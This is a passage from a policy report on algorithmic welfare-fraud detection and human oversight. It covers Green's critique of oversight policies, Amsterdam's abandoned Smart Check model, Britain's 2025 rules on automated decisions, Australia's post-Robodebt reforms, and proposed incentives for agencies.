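*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 40 such policies. Green concludes from the evidence that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement can then do harm by making a faulty tool seem acceptable. A minister can tell parliament that an official always makes the final decision, and the agency and its supplier can blame that official when something goes wrong.

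Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. He also said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

Michigan's experience supports much of this argument, since staff involvement there was often a poor check. But Green's claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee these tools. The experienced staff in HMRC's pilot caught many wrong flags because they had a second source of evidence, the payroll records, and knew how to read it. Several experiments with specialists doing their usual work also found little or no automation bias.

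Green's demand for evidence still holds despite this objection, and an agency could meet it fairly cheaply. It could put 100 flags it knows to be wrong into officials' normal workload without telling them which ones. If the officials reject 90, the agency has good evidence that its oversight works. If they reject only 10, it should not tell parliament that a human checks every case. The test should use the normal workload because officials may perform much better with an hour for each file.

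Approval in advance can fail too, because an agency may not keep the checks on which the approval was based. An outside board approved HMRC's data match after seeing the pilot results, but HMRC had already dropped the payroll check that helped produce them. Green's review would need to cover later changes to the process. Otherwise, an agency could win approval with careful checks and then remove them when it was short of staff.

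European governments could adopt something like Green's proposal for their own agencies. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that a supplier has no grounds under EU law to challenge a public authority for refusing to use an AI system or for assessing its effects more thoroughly than the AI Act requires.

### Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications and dropped it

In 2021, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model for selecting social assistance applications to investigate. The city wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and it followed much of the advice from critics of earlier systems. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project after the city gave them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

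According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained the model on historical data to look for patterns associated with past applications that had required further investigation. The model used 15 data points about each application, and an employee then checked the result. The blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine". Roughly, this type of model adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score.

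Other facts can be related to nationality, so leaving it out of the 15 data points would not be enough to make the model fair. The city therefore tested the results for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. One such test compares how often the model flags correct applications from different groups. In an invented example, the model wrongly flags 120 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women. The developers can give some of the old cases more weight and retrain the model. If it then wrongly flags 90 men and 110 women, the total is still 200, but more of the mistakes now affect women.

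Something similar seems to have happened in Amsterdam. According to the blog post, early versions of the model were biased against migrants and men, and the developers reweighted the data. The city then used the revised model on live applications. A project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The city found that the model was not fair or effective enough and scrapped it.

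A model can pass a test on old files and still fail on new applicants, who may differ from the people in those files. Old files also reflect whom officials chose to investigate, as in the feedback loop of the Dutch childcare model. Ending Smart Check did not guarantee fair treatment, because Amsterdam's employees still have to choose which applications to investigate, and they may have biases that nobody has tested as thoroughly as the model's.

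The city had spent "a vast amount of time and money", according to the investigation. It could still stop, probably because it had defined the pilot's purpose in a way that allowed for failure. In the register entry, the city commits to deciding after the pilot whether this way of working is better for its residents. Robodebt's pilot also went badly, but stopping would have left a gap in the Australian budget, whereas Amsterdam mainly had to accept that it had already spent the development money. Amsterdam's decision shows that an agency can run a live test and accept an unwelcome result, though one cancelled model does not prove that fair fraud detection is impossible.

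### Britain now allows more automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR's ban after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

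A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has a significant effect, the agency must tell the person about it and allow them to respond, to get an official to intervene and to contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, including health records, so a disability claimant has more protection than a parent claiming child benefit.

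HMRC's procedure in autumn 2025 would probably have met all four requirements, even if a court had considered the suspensions fully automated. HMRC wrote to parents, accepted their evidence, had staff deal with it and reconsidered decisions on request. But it had already stopped the payments, and the new safeguards do not require an agency to wait for a reply first.

The Act's separate rules for law enforcement let an authority skip the usual safeguards if telling a suspect about a decision would make it harder to detect a crime. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This exemption makes sense when a warning would help a gang move its money, but it also means that an innocent person's case is checked after the decision has been made.

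Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. Ministers can decide this for certain cases through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. They could say that an official who sees only a risk score is not meaningfully involved, or they could set a much lower standard. The ICO began consulting on guidance in March 2026.

### Australia has not yet passed its promised framework

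The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government agreed to consider the framework (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarised the responses in August 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

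The independent MP Kate Chaney lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across the federal government. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on her website, reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

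For now, agencies must follow general administrative law and the legislation for each programme. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, says that a computer system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. It also warns that automation can quickly produce many inaccurate decisions. Senate committees examine whether a proposed law would let a computer make decisions that require judgement, or apply fixed criteria where each case should be decided on its merits.

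This gives parliament a chance to question a scheme before it begins. It would not have solved Robodebt's main legal problem, because allowing a computer to issue debts does not make it lawful to calculate them from averaged income. The budget rules that followed the royal commission deal with that problem more directly.

### Four ways to change what an agency gains

Counting wrongful determinations against an agency's savings gives it a reason to check results carefully. The count should not depend on who appeals, because in Michigan most of the findings that nobody had appealed were overturned on review. Independent auditors could instead re-examine a random sample of determinations.

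Take an invented agency that sends out 10,000 unchecked bills of £1,000 each and reports £10 million. Auditors examine 400 and find 100 wrong, which suggests that about 2,500 of the 10,000 are wrong. If the agency had checked every flag at £22 each, the cost of DWP's Housing Benefit reviews, it would have recovered £7.5 million and spent £220,000. The finance ministry therefore needs to deduct an amount *k* for each pound wrongly charged, such that

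£10 million − *k* × £2.5 million < £7.5 million − £0.22 million.

This gives *k* > 1.09. The ministry must deduct slightly more than the wrongful bills, because otherwise the agency still gains by saving the cost of the checks. If a check costs £200, *k* must exceed 1.8. These deductions are much smaller than those needed when only a quarter or a tenth of wronged claimants appeal.

No agency in the six cases worked this way. American food assistance comes closest, since states with high error rates face penalties, but three states settled allegations that they had biased their reviews. The auditors should therefore not work for the agency whose savings their findings could reduce.

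**Funding fraud checks independently of the money they recover** removes the reward for finding more debts. The Dutch ministries stopped measuring the yield of their benefit checks in early 2019, but the highest court ended the all-or-nothing approach that October, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the funding change. California's experience suggests that independent funding is not enough. The federal government paid most of the state unemployment agency's operating costs, yet the agency first checked too little and then froze too many payments. An agency that doesn't report yield still needs to measure how much fraud it misses, as Britain does by reviewing random samples of benefit claims.

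The duty with the clearest practical example is **waiting for the claimant's reply before suspending payment**. HMRC now gives parents at least a month to reply. It found about 9,300 people ineligible in its first rollout. Paying each of them for another month, at the rate for two children, would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million HMRC says the rollout saved. Eligible parents who replied in time would have kept their benefit. The same wait could have cost California hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rule needs an exception for strong evidence of identity theft. Waiting also does little for people who never see the letter, because an agency can wait a month and then treat their silence as proof.

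**Publishing a tool's precision**, the share of its flags that are correct, lets legislators and claimants see how often it is wrong without telling fraudsters which features trigger a flag. The figures for DWP's Housing Benefit tool became public only because a campaign group obtained them. Publication may also help officials, since people in the experiment on hiring software checked its results more carefully when they knew about its errors.

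An agency could inflate its precision by counting everyone who fails to reply as a fraudster. Suppose it flags 1,000 claims, proves that 300 are ineligible, finds 400 eligible and hears nothing from the other 300. Its precision could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It should publish all three counts and telephone or visit a random sample of the people who did not reply.
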